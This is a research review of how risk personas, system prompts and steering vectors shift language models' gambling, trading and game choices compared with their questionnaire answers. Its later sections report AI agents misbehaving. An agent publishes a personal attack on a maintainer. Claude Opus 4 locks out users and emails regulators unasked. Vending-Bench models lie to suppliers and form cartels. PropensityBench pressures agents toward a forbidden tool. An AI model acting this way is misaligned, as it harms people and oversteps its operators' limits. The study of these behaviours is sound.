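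- Big Five descriptions (two methods) describe someone outgoing, imaginative, careless and so on, without mentioning risk.

Adding any large vector changes a model's output somewhat, so Kocielnik and colleagues compared each effect with the effects of eight random vectors. An effect passed this control if it went in the intended direction and was more than 3.5 times the standard deviation of the random effects. The table gives the median effects in units of that standard deviation.

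| Source of the vector | Effect on game choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (DOSPERT), 6.9 (Big Five) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Together, the two families of descriptions had a larger effect than the control in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. A vector built from descriptions of a gambler or a skydiver typically made a model describe itself as a risk-taker, but changed its game choices no more than a random vector did. Even at doses as high as 8, the descriptions had no reliable effect on choices.

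By contrast, vectors built from the model's own choices had a larger effect than the control in all 16 combinations for the game they came from, but they barely affected the questionnaires. They also kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. So even the vectors that most strongly affected risky choices worked on only one task each, and these models show little sign of a single internal setting for boldness.

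### How much of a directive is wording

Vectors built from task instructions were the only family that shifted both questionnaire answers and game choices. They exceeded the control in 24 of 32 questionnaire combinations and 11 of 16 game combinations. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that words about quantity explained the effect on the games. They built twelve more vectors from surface features of the texts, including one that contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Although its text never mentions risk, this vector moved card choices about 1.5 times as far as the vector built from the command to take risks. A similar vector about making many pumps moved balloon choices nearly three times as far as the balloon version of the command.

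The researchers then removed from the task-instruction vectors everything they shared with the twelve surface vectors. The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices, or 14% when vectors with larger effects are given more weight, and their effect no longer exceeded the control's at any dose. By contrast, the own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on choices, and the task-instruction vectors kept about two-thirds of their effect on questionnaires.

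The 32% is easy to misread because, in these games, taking more risk means turning over more cards or making more pumps. Removing the idea of a large quantity therefore also removes part of what the instruction asked for. The instruction still makes the model turn over more cards, but the result weakens the idea that it does so by giving the model a bolder attitude, which might then carry over to other tasks.

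### The same texts as system prompts

Most operators can't add vectors to a model's activations, so they need to know what the same texts do in a prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by using many of the texts as system prompts. They compared effects on choices and answers with a measure called the behavioural share:

behavioural share = b / (|b| + |s|)

Here b is the change in the game score and s is the change in the questionnaire score. Each is positive if the score moves in the intended direction. If a prompt moves the game score by 2 and the questionnaire score by 6, the share is 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25. If the game score instead moves by 2 in the wrong direction, the share is −0.25. A share of 0.5 means both scores moved equally far, and a share of 1 means only the game score moved.

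The median share was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for descriptions of a person. A share of 0.15 means that the questionnaire score moves nearly six times as far as the game score. The table shows the share for each text and model.

| Text in the system prompt | Qwen | OLMo | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, cards | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Command, balloons | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
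| Stated intention, cards | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Stated intention, balloons | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Thrill-seeking person | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Person who takes risks in many areas of life | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Big Five profile | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Every share in the table is positive, so even the descriptions moved choices in the intended direction. Prompts also had larger effects than steering vectors at a dose of 1, by a median factor of 11, so a small share of a prompt's effect can still be a noticeable change in behaviour. The finding that descriptions never changed behaviour therefore applies to steering. The prompting results support a weaker claim, that a description changes a model's answers much more than its choices.

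The exact shares also depend on how the researchers scaled the scores. One unit on a card game may not equal one unit on a questionnaire, so we can't conclude from 0.51 that task instructions affect both equally. The difference between 0.51 and 0.15 is more informative because it compares texts on the same scales.

The stated intentions are the most useful rows for an operator. They name an attitude and a task, but not a number of cards. In three of the four models, their shares were at least as high as those of the commands in all but one case. In the fourth, Qwen, their shares were only 0.09 and 0.18. For the other three models, tying an attitude to the task may therefore be enough to affect choices, without naming an action. But the card version also explained that flipping more cards raises both the potential gain and the risk, which made it clear what a "gain-seeking" player would do.

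The comparison leaves out the text that most resembles an operator's persona. This text describes an AI assistant with a "risk-seeking and bold" personality that is drawn to large, uncertain gains and decides quickly. Kocielnik and colleagues built a steering vector from the text but did not test it as a prompt.

The models also had no chance to reason, which might have helped them act on a description. In the balloon task, they put only about 4% of the probability on valid answers.

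### Personas that reach the choice

Explicit risk personas do change the choices that larger models make. Okada and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct agents play a foraging game with locations numbered from 1 (safest) to 9. In the second half of the solo rounds, the average location was 3.11 with the "averse" persona, 4.45 with "neutral" and 7.18 with "risky". A predator caught the agents in 14.5%, 26.6% and 58.1% of rounds, respectively. None of these personas mentioned the game, but each stated an attitude to risk and an intention, such as leaning towards the bolder option.

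Risk personas also had very large effects on choices in the AI development race, in which Pham and colleagues tested several 2026 models. The third premise therefore holds for at least some personas. The steering results could differ because of the size of the model or because of the persona text, since "lean towards the bolder option" comes much closer to stating a choice than "seeks thrills and adventure". Giving both texts to the same large model would separate these explanations.

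*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested personas in a board game of world conquest. Personas associated with strategic thinking improved play, but only when an intermediate step translated them into explicit values for the game's decisions. The study measured how well the models played, so a persona could have changed their moves without improving their results.

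Some personas include explicit instructions for acting on the trait they describe. The "aggressive" persona in *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test built on the board game Ludo, instructs the model to prioritise capturing opponents' pieces over protecting its own.

### Moves and explanations in chess

Chess makes it easy to separate what a model does from what it says, because a program can judge a move without reading the model's explanation. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an experiment with 199 positions and 800 model calls. The model chose a move under a neutral prompt or as an aggressive player, a defensive player or a beginner focused on material (the value of the pieces on the board). A program checked that each move was legal and compared it with the choice of a simple chess engine. The experiment used separate positions instead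 of whole games so that an early difference could not affect later moves.

The aggressive persona chose the same move as the neutral prompt only 26.0% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the beginner and 17.0% for the defensive player. The personas therefore seem to have changed most of the moves, but some of this could be ordinary variation between runs. If two runs of the neutral prompt agreed only 40% of the time, for example, chance could account for most of the aggressive persona's differences. The style scores are better evidence, because the aggressive persona had the highest attack score and random variation would not be expected to favour attack.

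The personas also affected how well the model played. Its moves were less accurate with the aggressive persona than with the neutral prompt. It played best with the defensive persona, when 98.5% of its moves were legal and 70.5% were rated "best" or "good". So if an "aggressive" agent loses money, the persona may have worsened its judgement as well as raised its appetite for risk. Chess doesn't separate these two effects very well, since an attacking move may also be the safest one.

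### Checking the setting

An operator can't verify an agent's risk setting by asking how bold it is. Kocielnik and colleagues showed that a model's answers and choices can move in opposite directions. When they combined a vector built from a model's choices with one built from descriptions, the scores for answers and choices moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the description vector, the scores moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Some models therefore reported more caution while choosing more risk. An operator is unlikely to reverse the vector by accident, because doing so requires access to a model's internals, but the result shows that little inside these models keeps their answers consistent with their choices. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) similarly reports that steering for altruism and forgiveness usually changed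 both a model's choices and its justifications, but that the two could diverge.

A better check is to give the agent the same choices with and without the instruction, and compare what it does. The choices should come from the task the agent will perform, because an effect on one task may not carry over to another. In their June study, Kocielnik and colleagues recommend asking the agent any questions in a separate conversation, so that the questions can't influence its choices.

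## Risk personas in agents that act over many steps

Most of the experiments so far measured a single choice, such as one gamble, one bid or one number of cards. An agent that trades or bets all day makes thousands of linked choices, so a persona that changes each one slightly can change the overall result a lot.

### How a small difference grows

If an agent playing a slot machine has a 20% chance of stopping after each round, it will play 1/0.2 = 5 rounds on average. A persona that lowers this chance to 2% raises the average to 1/0.02 = 50 rounds. In an experiment with a single choice, this would look like a modest change, with the agent continuing 98% of the time instead of 80%. But if the agent loses $1 per round on average, its expected total loss rises from $5 to $50.

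Bet sizes compound too. Take a machine that pays three times the bet 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. A player who starts with $100 and wins 9 of 30 rounds, the expected number, ends with about $56 if they bet 10% of their balance each time, but only $19 if they bet 20%. (The Kelly rule, a formula for sizing repeated bets, would stake nothing here, because the machine loses money on average.)

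Differences in risk between personas grow over many steps when each choice adds to the one before, or when a loss changes the next choice. By contrast, an agent that resets its portfolio to 80% stocks each morning takes the same risk on the hundredth day as on the first.

### A rich gambler and a poor one

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each of up to 50 rounds, the model chose a bet or stopped. It was not told the machines' payouts or odds. All three machines paid twice the bet on a win. The player's chance of winning was 50% on one machine and 35% on another. On the third, it started at 40% and rose by 5 percentage points with each consecutive loss, up to 80%.

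Each persona played 50 sessions on each machine. The risk score is GPT-4.1's own rating, from 0 to 100, in each round.

| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average session length | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.11 rounds | 17.5 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.83 rounds | 40.2 |
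| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.39 rounds | 63.4 |

The poor persona's sessions were 34 times as long as the rich persona's and 4.8 times as long as the middle-income persona's. These lengths count the decision to stop as a round, so they understate the difference in betting. The 150 rich sessions contain only 166 decisions, of which about 16 were bets, so the rich persona usually refused to play. The poor persona placed about 5,600 bets and almost never chose to stop. At least half of its sessions reached the 50-round limit, and most of the others probably ended when the money ran out.

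Relative to starting balance, the poor persona wagered about 14 times as much per session as the middle-income persona, because it bet more per round and played longer. It bet an average of 13.5% of its starting balance per round, three times the middle-income persona's 4.5%, and played 4.8 times as long. In total, it wagered about five times its starting balance per session, while the middle-income persona wagered about a third.

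Playing for many rounds was not a good way to make money. On average, players break even on the first machine and lose 30 cents per dollar bet on the second. Dubedy describes the third as profitable for patient players, but someone who bets the same amount every round would win only about 45% of the time, if the odds reset after each win. To profit, they would have to bet more after a run of losses, but the poor persona's bets stayed small and steady.

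GPT-4.1 also labelled its strategy in each round. The label was almost always risk-averse under the rich and middle-income personas, and risk-seeking in about 85% of rounds under the poor one. But its reports were not very consistent. Under the poor persona, it described itself as both cautious and risk-seeking 302 times on the 35% machine, and its higher risk scores went with smaller bets across all machines (rank correlation −0.41).

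Dubedy concludes that the model hardly updated its beliefs, citing a correlation of only 0.032 between the round number and the poor persona's risk score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation pools three machines, and a player with accurate beliefs would have no reason to keep raising or lowering its score. Short runs also provide little evidence, since the results of ten typical rounds on the 35% machine are only about 1.6 times as likely on that machine as on the fair one. After 50 rounds the ratio is about 10, but GPT-4.1 gave "uncertain" as its verdict in 93% of all rounds on the 35% machine. The model probably learned too little, but testing this would require comparing its beliefs with what the results justified at each point.

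### Separating wealth, goal and wording

Each persona changes the balance, the goal and the wording about risk at once, so any of the three could explain the result. Playing a slot machine is a clear example of unnecessary risk, so the rich persona was following its instructions when it refused to play. The poor persona was instructed to take risks, and playing was the only way it could improve its finances.

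Dubedy acknowledges the difference in wealth but argues that the behaviour goes beyond the prompts, which never asked for 37 rounds. He explains it with prospect theory, which predicts that people take more risk when they are losing. But the poor persona had not lost anything when it began, and the personas would fall in the same order if they simply followed the goal text.

To separate the three parts, an experimenter could give each of them two versions and test all eight combinations:

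- **Balance:** $50 or $10,000.
- **Goal:** preserve your money, or improve your financial situation.
- **Risk wording:** avoid unnecessary risk, or take calculated risks.

Every bet should be the same share of the starting balance, such as 5%, so that both balances allow equally long play. The experimenter should also draw the wins and losses in advance and reuse them for all eight prompts, so that luck doesn't differ between prompts. With 50 sessions per prompt on each machine, this would take 1,200 sessions, compared with Dubedy's 450.

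The effect of the risk wording is then the average difference across the four pairs of prompts that differ only in that wording. A player with $10,000 who is told to take calculated risks should keep playing if the wording is the main cause, but still stop early if wealth is. A ninth prompt with a balance but no goal or risk wording would show the model's default behavior.

### Goals and the freedom to choose a bet

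An instruction that doesn't mention risk can still make an agent gamble more. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 and a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the bet. Each dollar bet loses 10 cents on average, so the best choice is to stop immediately. "Addiction" in the title refers to patterns of play that resemble problem gambling, such as betting more after losses, not to cravings.

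In half of the games, every bet was $10. In the rest, the model chose its own bet, from $5 to $100. Lee and colleagues also tested all 32 combinations of five optional additions to the prompt. The additions included an instruction for the model to set its own target amount and base its decisions on it, and another to maximize its reward.

A second game tested goals more closely. The model could either leave or choose one of three gambles, each of which lost money on average. The table gives the share of games that ended in bankruptcy.

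| Model | Slot machine, $10 bets | Slot machine, free choice of bet | Second game, no goal | Second game, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

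Setting a goal nearly doubled the average bankruptcy rate in the second game, from about 19% to 36%, while the instruction to maximize reward made no detectable difference. On the slot machine, the goal-setting and reward-maximizing instructions each raised the share of the balance that Llama and Gemma bet per round by about 5 percentage points.

A target above the current balance gives the model a reason to keep playing a losing game, because stopping means missing the target. The targets also didn't work well as stopping points, because models sometimes raised them during play. Counting only goals the models stated outright, this happened in 25% to 37% of games with the goal instruction and almost never without it.

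The freedom to choose a bet is harder to interpret, because it also allows larger bets. Lee and colleagues therefore gave Llama-3.1-8B one extra freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankruptcy | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 1.0 | $68 |
| The model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 1.9 | $37 |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 15.9 | $31 |
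| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 15.1 | $31 |

The model went bankrupt far more often when it could change its bet after a loss. Its average bet was smaller than under the first two rules, but it went bankrupt because it played more rounds. With a fixed $70 bet, it bet again after its first loss only 18% of the time, whereas it always bet again when it could choose a new amount. A limit on the size of each bet would therefore not have protected this agent.

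The models went bankrupt even when they were told the odds. Among prompts with the same number of added parts, those that stated both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates only 5 to 8 percentage points lower. In a separate experiment, the models were told that the game loses money and that stopping at once is best. When they could choose any bet up to $70, this information reduced bankruptcy from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma. Llama's rate fell from 82% to 47%, which is still very high. All six models are old, and some are small, so current models may do much better.

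### Trading agents with different risk settings

Few trading experiments change only the risk wording. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, using Qwen3-8B in two market simulators, StockAgent and TwinMarket. They kept the market information and the agent's holdings fixed and tested five risk profiles, from very tolerant to very averse. For each profile, three types of investor made ten decisions each. One type followed company value, another followed price trends and the third reacted to sentiment.

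More cautious profiles mostly led to smaller orders, but in five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, at least one step towards caution made the average order larger. For example, the average order from StockAgent's value investors rose from 0.26% of their wealth with the second most cautious profile to 2.10% with the most cautious one. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large, given how much orders usually varied between repeats. Orders also differed by more than the ordinary variation between repeats in 44% of comparisons between profiles that were worded differently but had the same meaning.

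Cao and colleagues measured only single orders. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports longer records from a company that runs trading agents for its users. The 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for three weeks. Users set five sliders, including one for risk and one for trading activity, and software turned these settings into prompt text.

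The busiest agents made over 6,000 decisions, so even a small change in behavior could add up. A setting that made an agent one percentage point more likely to trade at each decision would lead to 60 extra trades. With a fee of 2.3% per trade and a tenth of the account in each, the fees on those trades would use up about 13% of the money. The sliders could also have the opposite of their intended effect. In tests before launch, the prompt suggested minimum percentages for how often an agent should watch instead of trade, and agents with the activity slider at 5 traded less than those at 3. Removing the percentages corrected this.

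The same team's later fleet used leverage, which multiplies gains and losses. At 5 times leverage, a 1% fall in price loses 5% of the money staked. Most of the fleet's accounts used play money at live prices. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that each step up the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage. Leverage at the highest level would therefore be 1.7 higher than at the lowest, compared with a median leverage of 5. When users named a leverage in their instructions, the agents followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84). But users chose their own settings, so those who set the risk slider high may also have written bolder instructions.

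Agents that followed price trends with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum had most of the worst losses. They held about 11% of positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because its losses have used up the money behind it. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. The number of trades alone can't explain this difference, because the agents at the maximum setting also had far more liquidations per position. An operator who checked only the risk slider would have missed the most dangerous setting.

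### Telling a prompt effect from luck

ForkLog reports that in season 1.5 of Alpha Arena, a public trading contest run by the company Nof1, models traded US stocks in several competitions with different rules. "New Baseline" gave them news, memory and a chance to learn from their own results, while "Monk Mode" focused on preserving capital. Comparing a model's profits in the two would not show what the capital-preservation prompt did.

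Which prompt earns more depends on whether the market rises or falls, even when the prompts' effect on risk is the same. Suppose one prompt leads an agent to hold 80% in stocks and another leads it to hold 30%, with the rest in cash. If stocks rise by 10%, the first agent gains 8% and the second gains 3%. If stocks fall by 10%, they lose those same percentages, and the ranking by profit reverses.

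Second, small chance differences change a run's result. Barton and colleagues ran pairs of identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. One pair ended at −$88 and +$21, another at +$17 and −$38. Groups with identical prompts ended about $3,500 apart. If monthly returns had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across runs, a true difference of 2 points between prompts would reach twice its standard error only with about 160 independent runs per prompt. Running 160 copies in the same month wouldn't be enough, because they would all face the same market.

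A change in the agent's behavior is much easier to detect than a change in its returns. Order sizes, leverage and the share of money in stocks respond directly to the prompt and depend less on later price movements. An experimenter can also replay the same market history under each prompt, many times and over many periods.

### Why these effects look larger than those in card games

The slot machine results seem to conflict with Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that describing a bold person changes a model's answers much more than its choices (a median behavioural share of 0.15). Part of the explanation is that Dubedy's personas do more than describe a person. In a game where the only options are to play or to stop, "avoid unnecessary risk" is close to a directive to stop. The instruction to set a target works similarly, because it gives the model a condition for continuing.

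Compounding explains some of Dubedy's results but not all. The middle-income persona stopped at about 13% of its decisions and the poor one at about 0.1%, a gap large enough to make the poor persona's sessions 4.8 times as long. But the rich persona usually stopped at its first decision, before anything could compound, so the prompt must have had a very large effect on that single choice.

A test in which an agent commits only once can make it look much safer than it is over many steps. Kocielnik and colleagues had models commit in advance to a number of cards or pumps, so the models could not react to a loss. One of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, went bankrupt in 5% of Lee and colleagues' games when it committed to one bet and in 85% when it could choose again each round.

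Model size may also contribute. In Lee and colleagues' second game, setting a goal raised the bankruptcy rate by 16 to 33 percentage points in the four commercial models, but by less than 4 in Llama and Gemma, which have 8 and 9 billion parameters. The comparison is imperfect, because the commercial models saw the options in a different order and their developers don't publish their sizes. Small size also didn't make Llama resistant to every change, since it responded more than any other model to being free to choose its bets.

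An experiment that could separate most of these explanations would give GPT-4.1 a pure description of a thrill-seeker, with a fixed balance and no goal, and record how often it stops in each round. If the description slightly lowers the chance of stopping and sessions become much longer, compounding is enough to produce a large effect. If the chance of stopping doesn't change, the goal text probably caused most of the effect in Dubedy's experiment.

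## Side effects: choices and actions the instruction was not about

In the experiments so far, the instruction was about the bets, bids and card choices being measured. The fourth premise of the worry about "be aggressive" is that the instruction also changes other choices. A trading agent might use brighter colours in a client's report, which hardly matters, or skip a compliance check, which matters a lot. Researchers can measure effects on trivial choices quite precisely, because they can offer options that differ only in colour, but the evidence on harmful actions is much messier.

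### A risk preference that changes the colour of a phone case

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested models that were simulating users. Each prompt described a user who liked or disliked risk. In one question, the user owned two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, and the model had to say whether they would use the vivid tangerine or the muted pewter one. In another, which checked that the persona worked at all, the user chose between two regions with the same expected sales, one where sales were variable and one where they were stable. The user's attitude to risk should affect the choice of region but not of phone case.

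When the prompt didn't mention such everyday preferences, they shifted with the risk preference in all 13 models, including GPT-5.5. This isn't necessarily a mistake. A model that has to imagine a risk-taker may imagine someone who likes bright colours, and nothing in the prompt rules that out. To find out whether an operator could prevent the shift, Ren and colleagues compared three conditions:

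- **Unstated:** the prompt gives only the risk preference.
- **Directional:** the prompt adds a colour preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
- **Neutral:** the prompt adds that the user has "no consistent leaning in color saturation".

They measured the shift with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model chooses tangerine 70% of the time for the risk-loving user and 45% of the time for the risk-averse one. The distance is then 0.5 × (|0.70 − 0.45| + |0.30 − 0.55|) = 0.25. With only two options, this equals the size of the change in the probability of either one. The distance is zero whenever the probabilities are the same for both users, even if the model chooses pewter 90% of the time.

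In the main test, Ren and colleagues built 477 test cases from 40 question texts. Some cases paired a risk preference with colours, and others paired a user's patience with sounds. They ran the cases on five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters and counted a choice as shifted if the distance was above 0.15. When the prompt stated a preference, 0% to 3.6% of cases shifted, depending on the model. When the prompt said that the user had no preference, 37.7% to 76.3% still shifted. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap.

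The gap also appeared on 160 newly written questions, where 51% to 81% of choices shifted under the neutral prompt. The neutral sentence seems to have left the original association in place. Of the 1,240 worlds where a choice shifted under both the unstated and the neutral prompts, it shifted in the same direction in 1,237.

The effect varies a lot between models and subjects. Vivid colours and risk-taking could be linked because both are intense, so Ren and colleagues also tested red against blue at equal saturation. OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-32B shifted on almost none of the 40 questions, while Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3.5-9B shifted on more than four-fifths.

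Stating a preference worked better but sometimes had its own side effect. Users who preferred muted colours also chose fewer risky sales regions. In Qwen3-32B, negative preferences like this one reduced the persona's effect on its intended choices to 82% of the usual size. An operator who asks an agent to be aggressive and to write in a restrained style may therefore get less aggression than the first instruction alone would produce.

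### Why "no preference" has so little effect

Ren and colleagues asked the models which colour preference the neutral sentence in the prompt stated. The models usually answered correctly, even on questions where their choices shifted, so they had processed the sentence.

The risk preference could reach the colour choice in two ways through attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. The model might incorporate the preference into its representation of the colour sentence while reading the persona, or it might draw on the preference directly while comparing the two phone cases. Ren and colleagues blocked each route in turn. Blocking the route through the colour sentence reduced the average shift in only one of the five models. Blocking the direct route reduced it by 72% to 88% in all five, and the models could still report the user's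 neutrality almost perfectly.

Stating a colour preference doesn't remove the persona's direct effect on the choice, but mostly outweighs it. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either case, and a risk-loving persona adds 3 to the log-odds of tangerine (the natural logarithm of the odds of tangerine against the other case). The probability of tangerine rises from 50% to 95%. If a stated preference for muted colours has already subtracted 10, the same addition raises the probability from about 0.005% to 0.09%, a change nobody would notice. A statement of no preference subtracts nothing, so the persona has its full effect. In the five models, a stated colour preference shifted the log-odds by 6 to 37, while the persona shifted them by about 3 to 10 in neutral choices.

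Blocking the direct route is a poor fix because the model also uses that route to apply the risk preference where the operator wants it. When Ren and colleagues blocked the 20% of attention heads (the model's separate attention units) that contributed most, the average distance fell from 0.328 to 0.096, but the persona lost almost half of its intended effect. Among changes to the prompt, explicit limits on the persona's scope, prohibitions and detailed backstories all failed to remove the shift consistently. Limiting the scope and also naming an ordinary default worked on most tasks, because it gave the model a specific option to favour. This suggests that "be aggressive, but only about trades" is a weaker safeguard than an instruction that also specifies what the agent should do elsewhere.

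Irrelevant details can also change how strongly a persona instruction affects the choices it was meant to influence. The prompts for 60 investment questions specified that the user had no colour preference and that the funds' brochure colours were random. When the more volatile fund had the vivid brochure, the risk-loving persona chose that fund 95.0 percentage points more often than the risk-averse persona did. When the colours were swapped, the difference fell to 69.5 points. This gap of 25.5 points is an average over five models. Three had large gaps and two had almost none. The models identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time, so they hadn't confused colour with risk. Instructing them to ignore the colours did not remove the gap.

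These results show spillover under controlled conditions, but they are weaker evidence about harmful actions. The phone cases were equally good, so a slight influence could decide the choice, whereas an agent has strong reasons to carry out a compliance check. Those reasons could outweigh an association with boldness, just as a stated colour preference does. The models were also describing users instead of acting for an operator, and Ren and colleagues tested the commercial models mainly in the unstated condition.

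### An agent that attacked a maintainer

The best-known case of an agent going far beyond its task began in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally, and later posted an apology.

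The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, and a text file named SOUL.md defined its character. After the operator came forward anonymously, Shambaugh published the file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instructions "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary". It contains no instruction to attack anyone, and its "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh points out that it also contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. If these lines caused the agent's public attack on his reputation, that would be a serious case of spillover from a description of a confident programmer.

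It is much less certain that they did cause it. The operator switched between several models from several providers, and the published account doesn't identify which one wrote the post. The file also changed over time. Its text invited the agent to make updates, and the operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which could have influenced its edits. If the agent added the line itself, the operator's words explain even less of what happened.

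A person may also have been more involved than the operator admits. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The evidence for autonomy is that the agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, and that the code change, attack and apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. But the operator is anonymous, the file could be invented, and nobody has published logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

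Even if the agent acted alone, other instructions could have mattered as much as its personality. The operator had told it to blog frequently about its work, so it had somewhere to publish. When it reported comments on its code, the operator usually sent replies such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". These replies removed a check that might have stopped the post, even if the agent had been just as combative. An agent with a bland personality and the same freedom might have published something similar. We also don't know how many agents ran with files like this one and never attacked anybody.

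The operator responded to the incident with another tone instruction. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that when the agent flagged negative feedback, the operator claims to have told it only, "You should act more professional." The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

### Prompts that ask for boldness

Anthropic had described a closer link between bold wording and unrequested action nine months earlier. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 warned about prompts such as "take initiative", "act boldly" and "consider your impact". Anthropic's testers gave Opus 4 access to a command line in simulated settings where its users were doing something seriously wrong. When the system prompt included one of these phrases, the model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists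 and the police.

In the printed example, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a pharmaceutical company and found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. The user had asked a simple, loosely related question, but the model emailed regulators and copied in a news organisation before the user could intervene.

The prompt in this example asked for much more than a bold manner. It told the model to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures, so sending the email was partly compliance. Anthropic reports similar but somewhat less extreme actions with subtler prompts. It gives no rates with and without the bold wording, so the size of the wording's effect is unknown.

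For the system card, a classifier searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 for Opus 4 (14%) and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4 (9%). These counts don't compare different prompts, but they suggest that a bold phrase can add to a tendency the model already has. A milder form of this tendency appeared in ordinary programming, where Opus 4 tended to clean up a whole piece of code when the user had asked for one change.

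Anthropic noted that reporting fraud may be right in principle but could go badly wrong if the agent has incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite initiative in ethically questionable situations. Opus 4 is now an old model, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. Those tests measure a different behaviour, so we can't infer from that progress how current models respond to "act boldly".

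### "Whatever it takes"

Some prompts tell an agent to succeed instead of describing a character. In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent manages stock and prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The system prompt tells the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance.

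Several models have lied and colluded under this instruction. The business magazine Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 invented quotes from other suppliers to get better prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete at the same location, the model organised a price cartel that set standard snacks at $2.50 and water at $3.00.

Other models behaved differently on the same benchmark. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deceptive and power-seeking tactics, but that the company found none in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and it performed worse on the benchmark. Andon Labs' next report, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, describes a return of the old tactics in Claude Fable 5. The model lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor, and it formed price-fixing cartels in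 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Claude identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

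If every model received the same instruction, it can't explain these differences. We also can't tell how much it contributed, because none of these reports compares it with a milder version. *Andon Labs*, a page of third-party notes on Mythos Preview's system card, quotes an Arena prompt that adds a second source of pressure by threatening less profitable agents with shutdown.

Lying to a supplier is also a debatable example of spillover here. An operator who writes "whatever it takes" probably wants effort, not fraud, but the phrase literally covers both. "Be aggressive" gives less explicit permission to lie, so we can't assume it would have the same effect.

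### Pressure to use a forbidden tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested a clearer boundary. It gave agents a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The system prompt forbade the harmful tool and described its consequences. The safe tool always failed with an error the agent couldn't fix, so the agent could finish the task only by breaking the rule.

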